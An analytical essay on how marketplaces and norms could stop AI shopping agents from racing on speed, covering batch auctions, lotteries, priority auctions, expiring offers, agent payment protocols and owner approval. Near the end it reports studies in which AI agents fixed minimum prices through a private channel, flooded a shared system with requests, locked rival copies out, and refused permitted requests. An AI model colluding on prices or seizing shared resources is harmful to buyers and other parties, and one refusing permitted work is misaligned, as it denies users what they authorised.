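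A fast agent can still gain by waiting. If a batch closes at 12:10:00, an agent that needs six seconds to prepare an offer can start at 12:09:54 and use everything that has happened by then. An agent that needs 204 seconds has to start by 12:06:36. *How Strategic Traders Disrupt Auction Efficiency* (@escholar, 2025) presents a model in which traders distort the price of a batch by choosing when to enter it. The proposed remedies are a random closing time, as in the candle auctions described earlier, and fees that depend on when an order arrives.

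### Taiwan gives up its batches

Evidence from real batch auctions is scarce because nearly all large exchanges trade continuously. Taiwan's stock exchange traded in batches until 23 March 2020. It shortened them from 25 seconds to 5 between 2010 and 2014, and Twu and Wang (2017), in *Call Auction Frequency and Market Quality*, judged five seconds the best compromise between efficiency, liquidity and stability. The 2020 switch to continuous trading let researchers see what happened when speed began to matter.

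Indriawan, Pascual and Shkilko (2021), in *On the Effects of Continuous Trading*, compared 100 large Taiwanese companies with similar ones in South Korea, where the trading rules had not changed. They measured losses from sniping and from better-informed traders by how far the price moved against a firm in the 15 seconds after someone accepted its offer. These losses rose by 36.4% relative to Korea, as Budish and his co-authors would have predicted.

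Investors' total trading costs rose by only 5.1%, because the other part of the spread, which covers the offer-maker's remaining costs and profit, fell by 10.9%. That part may have fallen because firms could buy and sell what they needed more easily when they no longer had to wait for the next batch. These percentages come from separate regressions and aren't fully consistent. In money terms, sniping losses rose by about 1.7 per 10,000 traded and the other part fell by 1.9, which would leave the total slightly lower. The increase in sniping losses is therefore better established than the increase in total costs. Among the least traded third of the shares, total costs didn't change.

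Citadel Securities' *Continuous Trading vs Frequent Batch Auction* (2022) reaches the opposite conclusion about the same event. It reports that the number of shares on offer near the market price more than doubled and that, compared with Hong Kong, volatility fell by 18% and volume rose by 15%. It estimates that investors save 550 million to 1.36 billion Taiwan dollars a year. Citadel Securities is a trading firm that makes offers to investors, so it has an interest in the answer. The savings estimate also uses short-term volatility as a stand-in for the spread.

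Most of the 18% comes from Hong Kong, where volatility rose by 12.5% while Taiwan's fell by 5.5%. Indriawan and his co-authors compared the daily price range with Korea's and found that volatility rose by 5.4%. Theory doesn't settle the matter, since the model in *Frequent batch auction versus continuous time auction under order cancellation* (2025) predicts that batches make trading easier but prices more volatile.

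Both studies found that volume rose. Citadel Securities counts this as a benefit, while Indriawan and colleagues attribute it mainly to sniping. The exchange also changed its rules just as the pandemic began, and it introduced new order types at the same time. Taiwan's experience supports, at most, the conclusion that batches reduced sniping and may have saved investors a little money. *On Frequent Batch Auctions for Stocks* (Jagannathan, 2019) adds some evidence that short batches do little harm. Feeding a given sequence of orders from a continuous market through one-second batches produced nearly the same trades and prices.

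### Slowing some messages down

A speed bump is a deliberate delay. The American exchange IEX delays incoming orders by 350 microseconds, which gives it time to update standing offers before those orders reach them. Traders can ask IEX to keep an offer in line with prices on other exchanges, and IEX makes those updates without the delay. Capponi and Zhu (2025) explain in *Auctioning Time to Mitigate Latency Races* that the design mainly protects standing offers from snipers. It doesn't change who wins a race between two traders, because it delays both equally.

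Delaying every agent's reply by the same amount doesn't change which one arrives first. If a marketplace held each reply for ten minutes before passing it on, Ines's agent would still reach Mara's more than three minutes before Tom's did.

A selective speed bump delays only some messages. In 2015 the Canadian exchange TSX Alpha began delaying most orders by one to three milliseconds, but exempted large orders that only added a standing offer. Firms could therefore cancel these offers while an acceptance was still delayed. Chen, Foley and colleagues found in *The Value of a Millisecond* (2017) that this protected the firms making offers on Alpha but raised trading costs in the wider market. But Anderson, Andrews and colleagues found no effect on market-wide costs in *Speed Segmentation on Exchanges* (2018).

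A selective delay would have protected Tom when the rail strike raised the bicycle's value to $300. If the marketplace held each acceptance for four minutes, even an agent at maximum effort would have time to withdraw the $230 offer. But buyers could no longer rely on any price they saw. Tom's agent could advertise $230 to attract interest, then withdraw the offer whenever it learned that someone had accepted and ask that person for more. To prevent this, the marketplace would at least have to keep pending acceptances secret.

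### Random turns and sealed offers

A marketplace can also let agents act in random order, as Kasbah and Project Deal did. Under that rule, a restaurant has no reason to pay for a faster agent, because it wouldn't get to answer any sooner. Being first may still be valuable, however. A customer's agent that takes the first acceptable proposal will now take a random one, and if there are three, it has a two-in-three chance of missing the cheapest.

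Adding a random delay to each message has a similar effect without fixed turns. If the marketplace holds every message for a random time of up to ten minutes, an agent that is 17 seconds slower than its rival will get through first about 47% of the time. But agents may respond by sending several copies of a message. If each copy gets its own random delay, an agent that sends ten copies will beat a rival that sends one about ten times in eleven.

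With sealed offers, sellers submit by a deadline, and nobody can read any offer until all are in. Ines's agent then gains nothing from replying in six seconds, and Omar's agent can't hold back its offer until it sees Tom's price and then undercut it by a dollar.

The rule for setting the price matters too. If the winner receives what it asked for, each seller's agent has to guess how much it can ask and still win. If the seller with the lowest offer wins but receives the second-lowest offer, like an eBay auction in reverse, each agent can enter its owner's limit. Tom, Omar and Ines would enter $200, $225 and $240, and Tom would sell for $225. But the auction experiments showed that many language-model agents don't enter their true limits unless someone makes them.

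Sealing fails if the offers leak. The marketplace could show them early to a favoured seller, or a buyer's agent could collect prices privately before the deadline and pass them on.

### Nothing is final until the end

When both sides care who they deal with, a marketplace can use deferred acceptance, a procedure Gale and Shapley published in 1962. Suppose Mara and Leo each want a new kitchen, and two builders, Nadia and Sam, each have time for one job. Both customers prefer Nadia. Nadia prefers Leo's kitchen, and Sam prefers Mara's.

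1. Mara's and Leo's agents both propose to Nadia's.
2. Nadia's agent holds Leo's proposal and rejects Mara's.
3. Mara's agent proposes to Sam's, which holds the proposal.
4. Nobody has any proposals left to make, so both deals become final.

If the first acceptance were binding and Mara's agent reached Nadia first, Leo would end up with Sam, even though he and Nadia would both rather work with each other. Under deferred acceptance, Nadia's agent can hold Mara's early proposal and drop it when Leo's arrives, so the order of the messages doesn't affect the final result.

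Shahidi and colleagues argue that few markets use this procedure because it requires people to rank so many options. An agent could produce the ranking from a short description of what its owner wants. They cite a study in which language models ranked large sets of paid tasks more accurately than people ranked smaller ones. But an agent that misunderstands its owner will still produce a bad match, and only the side that proposes is guaranteed to do best by ranking honestly. The procedure also doesn't set the price, so the parties have to agree on one beforehand or treat each price as a separate option.

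### Replacing the queue with a lottery

Public offices often give away appointments in order of arrival, which attracts scalpers. Hakimov, Heller and colleagues (2021), in *How to Avoid Black Markets for Appointments with Online Booking Systems*, studied the problem after Germany's Foreign Office asked for help. Scalpers were charging up to $500 for free appointments at German consulates in Beirut, Tehran and Shanghai. Their software booked every slot under a made-up name as soon as it appeared. When a customer paid, the software cancelled a booking and immediately rebooked the slot in the customer's name to get around the identity check.

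Researchers have proposed collecting applications for a period, such as a day, and then drawing lots for the slots. A cancelled slot goes into the next draw, so a scalper can't cancel a booking and pass the slot to a customer. Scalpers also can't offer paying customers better odds than people who apply directly.

In the 2019 working paper, Hakimov and colleagues describe an experiment with 240 people in groups of six. In each round, one person could pay 150 points to act as a scalper, and three or five of the others each wanted one of four slots. A slot was worth 50 to 100 points to each person who wanted one. The table covers the last five rounds under each set of rules.

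| | First come, first served | Lottery |
|---|---|---|
| Scalpers active, five people wanting slots | 79% | 20.5% |
| Scalpers active, three people wanting slots | 47% | 7.5% |
| Scalper's average profit, five people wanting slots | 22.8 points | −22.7 points |

The people who needed slots were also better off under the lottery. Some scalpers took time to learn that they could no longer make money. When five people wanted slots, 29 of the 40 scalpers were active in the first lottery round, but only 6 were active in the last.

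A scalper can still flood a lottery with false names. With five genuine applicants for four slots, each has an 80% chance of getting one. If a scalper adds 10,000 applications, that chance falls to about 0.04%. The scalper can't sell the slots it wins, but it could threaten to flood every draw until someone pays it to stop. Hakimov and colleagues point out that even a small application fee would make this threat too expensive to carry out.

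The lottery depends on an identity check at the appointment. Without one, a scalper could enter under false names and sell the slots it won. The American Economic Association's *Black market for appointments* (2021) therefore warns that a lottery is unlikely to work for concerts and big sporting events, where checking everyone would be too much trouble.

A lottery also assigns slots without regard to how much each person needs them. If five people's values are drawn uniformly at random between 50 and 100, a lottery for four slots yields 300 points of value on average, while giving the slots to the four who value them most yields about 317. That 5% loss may be acceptable in exchange for equal access to a visa interview. It is harder to justify for a bicycle, because buyers can show how much they want it by offering more.

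### In defence of the queue

First come, first served is simple and gives an immediate answer. Someone who books a slot knows the date at once and can buy a train ticket, while someone in a lottery has to wait and may have to apply again. The Taipei Times (2020) reported that Taiwan's stock exchange expected continuous trading to be more efficient and to give traders information before as well as after each trade. Citadel Securities points out that a trader in a batch can't know whether an order will succeed until the batch is over.

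Time priority can also encourage better offers. Suppose sellers can see each other's prices, and Tom's agent is first to offer $240. Under time priority, Ines's agent has to offer $239 or less to beat it. If the marketplace chose randomly between equal offers instead, Ines's agent could match $240 and have an even chance of the sale, so Tom's agent would gain less by naming a good price early. Sealed offers avoid this problem because sellers can't see each other's prices and copy them.

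A queue may seem fairer when people join it days apart. Someone who applied on Monday has a reasonable claim to go before someone who applied on Thursday, but a six-second lead usually shows only that one person had a faster agent. A marketplace could therefore serve each day's applicants before the next day's and use a lottery to order people who applied on the same day. Hakimov and colleagues suggest a similar system that gives people extra lottery entries for each period they have waited.

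A slow queue can still give a large advantage to people who join early, even when speed has no value. In Stockholm, where a waiting list is used to allocate rented flats, the wait has reached 20 years, and parents put newborn children on the list.

### Selling first place

A marketplace can also sell priority openly. The best evidence comes from blockchains, because anyone can inspect their records, including many failed attempts. *Flash Boys 2.0* (Daian, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2019) describes how trading bots on the Ethereum blockchain competed for profitable trades by repeatedly outbidding each other's transaction fees to go first. Much of the competition had moved from speed to fees, which went to whoever assembled the next block of transactions.

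Arbitrum, a network that processes transactions in bulk before recording them on Ethereum, originally handled them in order of arrival. Messages reach it by unpredictable routes, so a faster connection gives traders only a limited advantage. They instead send many copies of the same transaction, hoping that one arrives first. They pay fees on the failed copies, which also take up space on the network.

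Mamageishvili, Kelkar and colleagues (2023), in *Buying Time*, proposed Timeboost, a rule that ranks each transaction by a mixture of its arrival time and its bid. A higher bid can move a later transaction ahead of an earlier one. In their model, traders then spend most of their money on bids instead of speed, and the network can use the proceeds. Schlegel (2023), in *Transaction Ordering Auctions*, found that this kind of rule and a batch auction can raise similar revenue, depending on the length of the batch and how much of a time advantage a bid can gain.

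Arbitrum launched a simpler version in April 2025. Traders submit sealed bids for each minute of access to an express lane, and the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid. During that minute, everyone else's transactions wait an extra 200 milliseconds.

Capponi and Zhu compared Arbitrum with similar networks before and after the change. Duplicate transactions fell and the platform's revenue rose, as their model had predicted. Traders without priority failed more often when they competed for the same opportunity.

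*The Express Lane to Spam and Centralization* (Messias and Ferreira Torres, 2025) is much more critical. In its data, later extended to April 2026, three firms won 99.74% of the 494,608 auctions, and about 30% of express-lane transactions failed. The two studies are compatible because the share of all Arbitrum transactions that failed fell from 13.83% to 12.61% after the launch, even though failures were common in the express lane. That before-and-after comparison can't show how much of the fall Timeboost caused, so Capponi and Zhu's comparison with other networks is useful.

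The money goes to the Arbitrum DAO, the organisation of token holders that governs the network. It collected 2,442.84 ether, worth about $7.1 million, or roughly $14 per auction. Selini Capital and Wintermute, the two biggest winners before 2026, paid 2,088 ether between them. The trades made through their express lanes earned about 4,915 ether, so the DAO received about 42% of the measured profit.

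A firm called Kairos bought the express lane and resold access to it one transaction at a time. In February 2026 it added a service suited to two of the bidders, Selini and Wintermute, which began using this cheaper option instead of regularly bidding against each other. The average auction price fell to $5.65, from between $10 and $30.

Selling a whole minute of lane access in advance also forces bidders to guess what that minute will be worth. Mamageishvili, Schlegel and colleagues found in *TimeBoost* (2025) that bids predicted average profits over longer periods fairly well but the next minute's profits poorly. On average, winners used the lane in about 11% of the blocks in their minute. Messias and Ferreira Torres suggest selling shorter periods, which would cost less and might attract more bidders.

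Auctioning priority reduces wasteful spending on speed, but being first is still valuable. Suppose a restaurant marketplace sold the right to send the first proposal to agents that always accept the first one they receive. A restaurant that would earn $3 from the order could bid nearly $3. The marketplace would keep that money, the customer would still see no second offer, and restaurants might raise their prices to cover the bids. Returning the proceeds to customers would help, but not as much as getting their agents to compare offers.

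### How these rules fail

Waiting is the most obvious cost. A long batch makes speed less important but also gives a deal more time to disappear. Suppose the slower of two sellers' agents always has the better offer, so that the buyer's side and the seller's side together lose $40 whenever the 17-second gap decides the sale. Requests arrive at random, so on average they wait for half a batch. If c is the expected loss per second of waiting, the combined loss is about

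40 · 17/B + c · B/2

which is smallest when B = √(2 · 40 · 17/c). The table assumes that the deal is worth $100.

| Average time the deal stays available | Best length for a batch | Cases the gap still decides | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 hours | 11 minutes 40 seconds | 2.4% | $1.94 |
| 1 hour | 3 minutes 41 seconds | 7.7% | $6.15 |
| 100 seconds | 37 seconds | 46% | $37 |

If the faster seller always won, the loss would be $40. Batching therefore recovers most of the loss on an ordinary used bicycle, but almost none on the last hotel room in a busy city. Quicker agents would make batching work better because a smaller gap allows a shorter batch.

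Batching achieves little in a thin market, where a batch may contain only one offer. If sellers' offers arrive at random at an average rate of one an hour, a ten-minute batch that contains one offer has only about a 15% chance of including another, so the buyer usually waits and has nothing to compare. Sealed bidding has the same problem, and Timeboost's auctions attracted an average of only 2.43 bids.

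**Side deals.** Ines's agent can write directly to Mara's agent and offer the bicycle for $265 if she accepts within ten seconds. If Mara's agent doesn't know that a $240 offer is coming, it may well accept. Other sellers would then have to make early offers too, and the batch would lose the competition that made it worth waiting for. The marketplace can require offers made through it to stay open until the batch closes, but it can't control messages sent elsewhere. Kairos shows how large buyers can also avoid an auction through a private arrangement.

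A lottery rewards people for running duplicate agents. If ten people enter once each, everyone has a 10% chance of winning. If one of them enters ten agents under different names, that person's chance rises to 53%. Assigning turns at random has the same weakness. An exchange could divide a trade among equal offers in proportion to their size, but Citadel Securities notes that this gives traders a reason to ask for more than they want. Limiting how often one firm can win Timeboost's auction wouldn't help if the firm could bid under several names.

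Shahidi and colleagues expect false identities to become harder to detect as agents spread. They discuss digital identity documents, proof that each account belongs to a different human, and charges for each request or post. A charge of 10 cents per offer would hardly affect Tom, who sends one, but someone sending 10,000 would pay $1,000. An identity check works even against people who could afford the charge, though it requires everyone to trust whoever keeps the records.

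A marketplace that profits from speed may have little reason to adopt a rule that removes the reward for being first. In *A Theory of Stock Exchange Competition and Innovation* (2024), Budish, Lee and Shim argue that exchanges' private incentives may not lead them to fix the speed race, even when investors would gain. In a talk described by a16z crypto, Budish explains that modern exchanges earn their money by selling data and speed, not from trading fees. An exchange that made speed worthless would destroy demand for one of its own products. Indriawan and colleagues give trading fees more weight but reach a similar conclusion, because sniping adds to the volume on which exchanges charge those fees. They note that when the American operator Cboe won approval for batch auctions on one of its smaller exchanges in 2021, it planned to run them alongside continuous trading there.

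Marketplaces for agents might also be tempted to charge sellers for a faster connection, or to run their own shopping agents and let them see offers early. Shahidi and colleagues note that agents run by a platform can respond quickly and have privileged information, but may steer users towards what suits the platform. Capponi and Zhu suggest that platforms might accept the sale of priority as a reform because it gives them a new source of revenue. That revenue would also give platforms a reason to keep first place valuable.

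## What can be done where no marketplace sets the rules?

Batches and lotteries need someone to run them. If Mara's agent writes directly to the agents of Tom, Ines and Omar, nobody collects the offers or decides which ones count as simultaneous. The owners could still follow shared norms about how long an offer lasts and when an acceptance becomes final. Employers and job applicants have tried such norms for decades, with mixed results.

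### Hired by telephone in seven hours

*Turnaround Time and Bottlenecks in Market Clearing* (Roth and Xing, 1997) examines how American clinical psychologists found internships. Employers filled about 2,000 positions a year by telephone on a single Monday in February. They could not make offers before 9 a.m. and had to keep every offer open until 4 p.m. Applicants held their best offer so far and rejected the rest, so the process was a telephone version of deferred acceptance.

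In 1993 Roth and Xing watched one programme fill five positions from a ranked list of 20 applicants. Its directors didn't want to tie up an offer with someone who might hold it all day and then say no, so they made their first offers to numbers 1 and 2 and to numbers 3, 5 and 12, who had promised to accept at once. Those last three accepted, but numbers 1 and 2 went elsewhere. The remaining two positions went to number 10, who had made the same promise, and number 8, who had just phoned to say the programme was her first choice. The programme was full by 9:21, and number 4 never got an offer.

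The directors were worried about turnaround time, the time it takes to hear a rejection and make the next offer. Roth and Xing put it at about six minutes, which allows 70 turns in seven hours. That wasn't enough in their simulation of 200 applicants and 50 employers with four positions each, where the market took an average of 18 hours and 18 minutes to settle. About 90% of the applicants had an offer within an hour or so, while employers could still make many offers at once. After that, most employers had to wait for a rejection before calling anyone else.

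When Roth and Xing stopped the simulation at seven hours, about 17 of the 200 applicants had missed an employer when both sides would have preferred each other to their final results. Letting some or all applicants hold two offers instead of one raised that number to between 30 and 78. Open offers help the person who holds them but keep other people waiting.

Doubling the turnaround time doubled the time the market needed to settle. If the same proportion held, the market would settle in about 37 minutes with agents that took 12 seconds per turn, and in two months if each turn took eight hours because an owner was asleep. Speed that everyone shares can therefore improve matches, even when being faster than a rival only takes a deal away from them. Roth makes the general point in *What Have We Learned from Market Design?* that participants need enough time, or fast enough transactions, to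 consider the alternatives.

### Offers that expire at once

The recipient of an "exploding" offer must accept it immediately or lose it. Niederle and Roth (2009), in *Market Culture*, tested the effects of such offers in a laboratory. Five employers of different quality could each hire one of six applicants, and a match paid both sides the product of their qualities. Employers learned how good the applicants were from three scores that arrived over nine periods. The most valuable matches were possible only after the third score, because employers who hired earlier had less information about the applicants.

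The researchers compared three sets of rules. Under the first, employers could make exploding offers and acceptances were binding. Under the second, every offer stayed open. Under the third, offers could explode, but an applicant could back out of an acceptance for a fee of one point. The table covers the last five of 20 rounds.

| | Exploding offers, binding acceptances | Open offers only | Exploding offers, right to back out |
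|---|---|---|---|
| First lasting acceptance came after one score | 71% | 0% | 30% |
| First lasting acceptance came after all three scores | 0% | 77% | 60% |
| Share of the greatest possible value | 93% | 96% | 98% |

The last row leaves out one session in which an applicant never accepted an offer. Random matching would have achieved 75%, so the differences in that row are larger than they look. Compared with open offers, exploding offers gave the best employer a 16% weaker applicant on average and the second-weakest employer a 45% stronger one. Weaker employers therefore have a reason to defend exploding offers.

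When applicants had the right to back out after accepting, most employers kept making exploding offers. These offers did less harm because an early acceptance no longer took the applicant off the market.

Reacting quickly gave nobody an advantage in this experiment because everyone had the whole period to decide. When agents negotiate with each other, a short expiry would also exclude slow agents. If Ines's agent makes an offer that lasts ten seconds, an agent that needs six seconds can accept it but has no time to compare it with other offers, and one that needs 204 seconds can't accept it.

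The right to back out has worked outside the laboratory where people felt free to use it. More than 350 American universities have agreed that prospective graduate students don't have to answer offers before 15 April and can withdraw an earlier acceptance until then. Gastroenterologists adopted a similar rule when they brought back a central matching system, and 121 of 154 eligible training programmes joined it in 2006. But law students almost never go back on a promise to a federal judge. Judges kept making exploding offers, and in one survey students most often accepted on the first day the rules allowed offers.

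### Four norms for agents

Agents could adopt versions of these rules:

- Minimum validity: an offer stays open for at least five minutes, long enough for GPT-6 Astra to reply at maximum effort.
- A collection window: the buyer's agent tells every seller that it will compare all offers that arrive in the next ten minutes, and accepts none before then.
- A right to withdraw: the buyer can cancel within an hour for a small fee.
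- Disclosed deadlines: each offer gives the exact time at which it ends and says whether the seller can withdraw it sooner.

The last norm covers the offer's deadline, not the owner's. If Mara's agent had to reveal that she needs a bicycle by six, Tom's agent could wait until a minute before six and ask for more.

The withdrawal fee matters because agents can accept offers with almost no effort. Without a fee, Mara's agent could accept 50 bicycles and cancel 49, leaving those sellers to start again. With a $2 fee, the cancellations would cost her $98. But if she had accepted one bicycle at $265 and then found another at $240, she would still save $23 by switching.

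A promise to keep an offer open may not be binding. Under the Uniform Commercial Code, which nearly every American state follows for sales of goods, a merchant's signed promise to do so is binding for up to three months. A private seller like Tom can usually withdraw before anyone accepts, unless the buyer has paid for the promise. In Germany, an offer generally binds the person who makes it unless they say otherwise.

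### When waiting pays, and when it loses the room

Suppose Ines offers Mara a bicycle for $270, $30 below Mara's limit. Mara's agent has also written to Tom and Omar, whose replies could take up to 204 seconds. It doesn't know what prices they will ask, but similar bicycles sell for between $240 and $300, with every price in that range equally likely.

Waiting for the other two offers then saves Mara an average of $12.50. If Ines's bicycle would stay available for ten hours on average, the chance of losing it in 204 seconds is about 0.6%. Losing it would cost Mara at most her $30 gain, so the expected loss is at most about 17 cents. Her agent should therefore wait even if Ines doesn't promise to hold the bicycle. If Ines's offer were valid for five minutes, the agent could wait without that risk.

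Waiting is a mistake if Mara needs a hotel room on the night of a concert. One hotel has a room at $270, again $30 below her limit, and other guests take such rooms after 100 seconds on average. Her agent has asked two more hotels. Each has a one in five chance of having a vacant room at $240 and takes 204 seconds to answer.

If the agent books at once, Mara gains $30. If it waits, there is a 36% chance that at least one of the other hotels has a room, which would gain her $60. Otherwise it goes back to the first hotel, where there is an 87% chance that the room is gone. The average gain from waiting is therefore about $24, and Mara ends up without a room more than half the time.

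A hold would solve Mara's problem. If the first hotel kept the room for five minutes, waiting would be worth $40.80 on average, or $10.80 more than booking immediately. The hotel would bear the risk that demand falls, or that the going price rises while Mara can still book at $270. It could charge $5 for the hold, and both sides might be better off. Two agents can agree on a paid hold even if there is no general norm for holds.

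### Does it pay to follow a norm alone?

A buyer can often gain by using a collection window even if nobody else does, as in the bicycle example. But one patient buyer has little effect on the sellers' race. In the earlier restaurant example, moving from last to first was worth $2.60 per enquiry. If half of all customers' agents waited and ignored the order of arrival, that move would still be worth $1.30.

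A seller is more likely to lose by being the only one to follow a norm. If Tom's agent keeps a $250 offer open for five minutes, Mara's agent can use it as a fallback while it bargains with Ines, whose ten-second offer is too short to serve as one. Tom has given Mara something valuable and may not make the sale.

Buyers could change this by refusing short offers. If their agents ignored any offer that lasted less than five minutes, a ten-second offer would win no customers, and sellers would have to extend it. Niederle and Roth write that applicants' willingness to reject early offers has been a major factor in ending early hiring elsewhere. Where offers can expire quickly and acceptances are binding, a few people who accept early can restart early hiring, because other employers then hurry to avoid missing out.

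Such a refusal would normally work only if millions of people changed their habits, but with agents, a few AI companies could bring it about by changing the default settings. *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (Anthropic, 2026) found that agents built on the same model often make the same choice. In one test, 18 of 30 agents independently gave a piece of their project the same name. This tendency could help a good norm spread, but it could also cause a rush if all the agents ended their windows at noon.

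Without a norm, agents may race even when racing is self-defeating. In another of Anthropic's experiments, agents shared a system that could handle only a limited number of jobs. They had no way to coordinate, so they set up programs that requested a place 30 times a second. In one run, the system received 2.4 million requests and accepted only 117 jobs. Anthropic suggests a central forum where agents can agree on protocols, although it expects the results to depend on the model and its instructions.

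Letting sellers' agents negotiate the norms would be risky. When Anthropic put between three and eight agents in a pricing game and gave them a private channel, they agreed on minimum prices by the third round. Without the channel, they still used a public list to match each other's prices to the penny. Sellers' agents could easily use a channel meant for discussing validity periods to fix prices, so it would be safer if someone other than competing sellers wrote the standard.

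Reputation helped enforce promises among the psychologists. One programme director told Roth and Xing, "you see these people again." Anthropic notes that agents have no comparable reputation to lose and no court to turn to. Ines's agent, for example, could send ten-second offers to many strangers and never deal with any of them again.

The newest models may reach agreement more easily. Anthropic gave three copies of a model conflicting instructions for the same software. Copies of Mythos 5 reached a truce in 98% of runs, though sometimes only after one had locked the others out. Most runs with Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled. Each test used copies of a single model, so we can infer little from the results about how Mara's agent would negotiate with another company's agent.

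### What the agent protocols leave out

Agents from different companies need a common message format before they can follow any of these norms. Agent2Agent (A2A) is a general format for passing tasks between agents. A guide published by the Agentic AI Foundation explains that a task in version 1.0 is always in one of nine states, one of which can signal that the agent needs more input, such as its owner's approval. Google Cloud's *REST Resource* lists a time stamp in a task's status, and *What's New in A2A Protocol v1.0* explains that version 1.0 specifies these time stamps to the millisecond.

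A2A can record when a task changed, but it has no standard field for a price or for how long an offer lasts. An agent can write "open until 12:10" in an ordinary message, but the other agent may not treat it as a commitment. The time stamps would settle a dispute over who answered first only if both sides trusted the clock that produced them.

AP2, a protocol for payments by agents, is stricter about permission. *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* describes two modes. If the owner is present, they see the exact purchase and approve it. If not, they sign limits in advance, and the agent can sign any purchase within those limits. The merchant and the payment companies check the limits with ordinary code, so an agent can't use persuasion to get past the checks.

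AP2 recommends that this advance permission expire as soon as the task allows. That reduces the damage a faulty agent can do, but it could also cut a comparison short. If Mara wants her agent to collect offers for ten minutes, her permission has to last longer than that.

After using a permission for one purchase, an agent can't use it for another until the agent receives a rejection. Mara's agent therefore can't buy several bicycles with permission for one, or accept every offer and later cancel all but one, as graduate students can.

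The Agentic Commerce Protocol, which OpenAI and Stripe released in September 2025, also limits the payment. The agent receives a payment token that works with one merchant, up to a maximum amount and until a set time. AP2 leaves the details of shopping to other standards, such as the Universal Commerce Protocol, which lets a shop put an expiry time on a checkout. But a checkout comes after the agent has chosen a seller, when most of the bargaining is over.

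A negotiation needs several things that these protocols don't provide as standard: firm offers that stay open for a minimum time, a notice that the buyer is collecting offers until a stated time, and agreed terms for backing out. But AP2 lets developers define new limits, such as requiring the agent to get three offers before it buys. Merchants already sign the checkouts they send, so the agent could keep three as proof, though it might collect two without seriously considering them.

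In a newer project, Kern reports, Sierra and Meta are developing a Personal Agent Protocol so that businesses can recognise authorised agents. Reliable identities could give agents a reputation to protect. Zach Shefska, the chief executive of CarEdge, told Kern that a car dealer may reasonably check an agent's authority, but should give it the same written price as a human shopper. CarEdge would benefit from such a rule, but a collection window is useless to a buyer if sellers won't give the agent a price.

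### Waiting for a person to approve

A deal may disappear while an agent waits for its owner's approval. The table shows how likely this is for a bicycle that stays available for ten hours on average and a hotel room that stays available for 100 seconds.

| Time until the agent can accept | Bicycle gone | Hotel room gone |
|---|---|---|
| 6 seconds, no approval needed | 0.02% | 6% |
| 1 minute | 0.2% | 45% |
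| 10 minutes | 1.7% | 99.8% |
| 8 hours | 55% | 100% |

Asking for approval also prevents mistakes. Suppose 95% of the bicycles that Mara's agent chooses are worth $30 more to her than they cost, and the other 5% are the wrong size and cost her $100 each. If the agent buys without asking, she gains an average of $23.50. If she checks every choice and answers within a minute, she gains $28.45. If she takes eight hours to answer because she is asleep, she gains only $12.81. With these numbers, asking is worthwhile if she answers within about two hours.

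A sensible agent would therefore consult its owner if they are awake or the item is likely to remain available, and otherwise act within limits set in advance. Mara could let it spend up to $260 on a bicycle in her size from a seller with good reviews, and have it ask her about anything else. She would need to specify the size because a price limit alone wouldn't rule out a bicycle that doesn't fit her.

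An example from an earlier version of AP2 shows a different compromise. A user asks for "some cool red shoes in my size" and lets the agent buy without confirmation until a set time, but only if the shoes are refundable. The agent can buy quickly, and once the shoes arrive, the user can judge whether they are cool. In the European Union, consumers have 14 days to return most goods they buy online from a business. That right doesn't cover a hotel room booked for a particular night, or Tom's bicycle, because he is a private seller.

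If agents that ask their owners for approval keep losing to agents that don't, pressure to remove the approval step will grow. Anthropic warns that present institutions assume oversight at human speed is enough, and expects some to become agent-only where agents are faster or cost less. It also acknowledges that greater autonomy reduces oversight. The table suggests that people can safely wait a minute when buying bicycles, but often can't when booking hotel rooms on concert nights. A norm that gave every buyer a few minutes' hold would therefore also give agents' owners time to check.

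### What an agent owes its owner

Anthropic was consulting law firms and considering "negotiation norms" for dealings between models, according to 凤凰网's summary of the October 2026 *Financial Times* report. It was weighing how often an agent should check with its user during a negotiation and how suspicious it should be of the other agent. Anthropic declined to comment.

The user could sign a document confirming the agent's task and the rules it must follow. Colliander (2026), in *AI ska förhandla din lön*, compares this to a power of attorney. The document could state how long the agent must wait for offers and when it can act without asking. It would show what Mara had authorised, but it wouldn't oblige Tom's agent to do anything.

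Colliander also notes that Anthropic's report on Project Swap, the book-trading experiment, compares agents to American stockbrokers, who must pass licensing exams and seek the best available price for their clients. The researchers suggest that agents may need similar certification, along with a test of whether they have understood their client. A best-price duty would make it hard to justify an agent that always takes the first proposal, unless the deal was about to disappear.

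Owners may lose little if their agents are considerate towards other parties. In Project Swap, ruthless agents did better than agents told to help everyone get a book they liked, but by only 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1, according to Colliander. Owners could lose more in negotiations over a car or a salary, which people may value far more than a free book.

Most users have no contract that requires loyalty. *Loyal Agent Evals* (Greenwood, 2026), a report for Stanford's Loyal Agents Initiative, reviewed the consumer terms of Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok in April. None of the terms included a duty of loyalty, and all left users with much of the risk of relying on the output. Greenwood argues this is a commercial choice. Companies that sell software to law firms often agree to act as the firm's confidential agent, because lawyers need that protection to keep client communications privileged.

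Greenwood proposes that companies offering agents accept specific duties by contract, even if the underlying model's maker doesn't. These duties include following the user's instructions, staying within the user's limits and disclosing conflicts of interest, such as a payment from a seller. A separate file would record the user's spending limits, approved sellers and preferences, and how freely the agent can act.

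Greenwood tested whether GPT-4o-mini could follow such a contract in 47 invented situations. The model offered the user a chance to confirm in all of them. A second model judged its full response acceptable in 33 of 40 consumer cases and all seven business cases. In some of the failures, the agent refused a request that it had permission to carry out. Such caution also causes delay, and a time-limited offer could expire while the agent asked an unnecessary question. The situations were few and hand-picked, and GPT-4o-mini is an old model, so the scores are weak evidence about current agents.

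The confirmation test reflects an existing law, the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which nearly every American state has adopted. It lets a person undo a transaction with someone else's automated system if they made a mistake, the system gave them no chance to correct it, and they report it promptly. A shop whose agent closes sales in milliseconds without a confirmation step may therefore have to reverse some of them. The rule covers an individual's own error, so it may not help Mara if her agent made the mistake.

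### Laws against jumping the queue

Lawmakers have regulated fast buying software mainly in ticket sales. The US Better Online Ticket Sales (BOTS) Act of 2016 bans getting around the technical measures that ticket sellers use to enforce purchase limits or the order of a queue. It also bans reselling tickets obtained this way if the reseller took part or should have known. The Act covers public events at venues that hold more than 200 people. Buying quickly is legal as long as the buyer respects the seller's controls.

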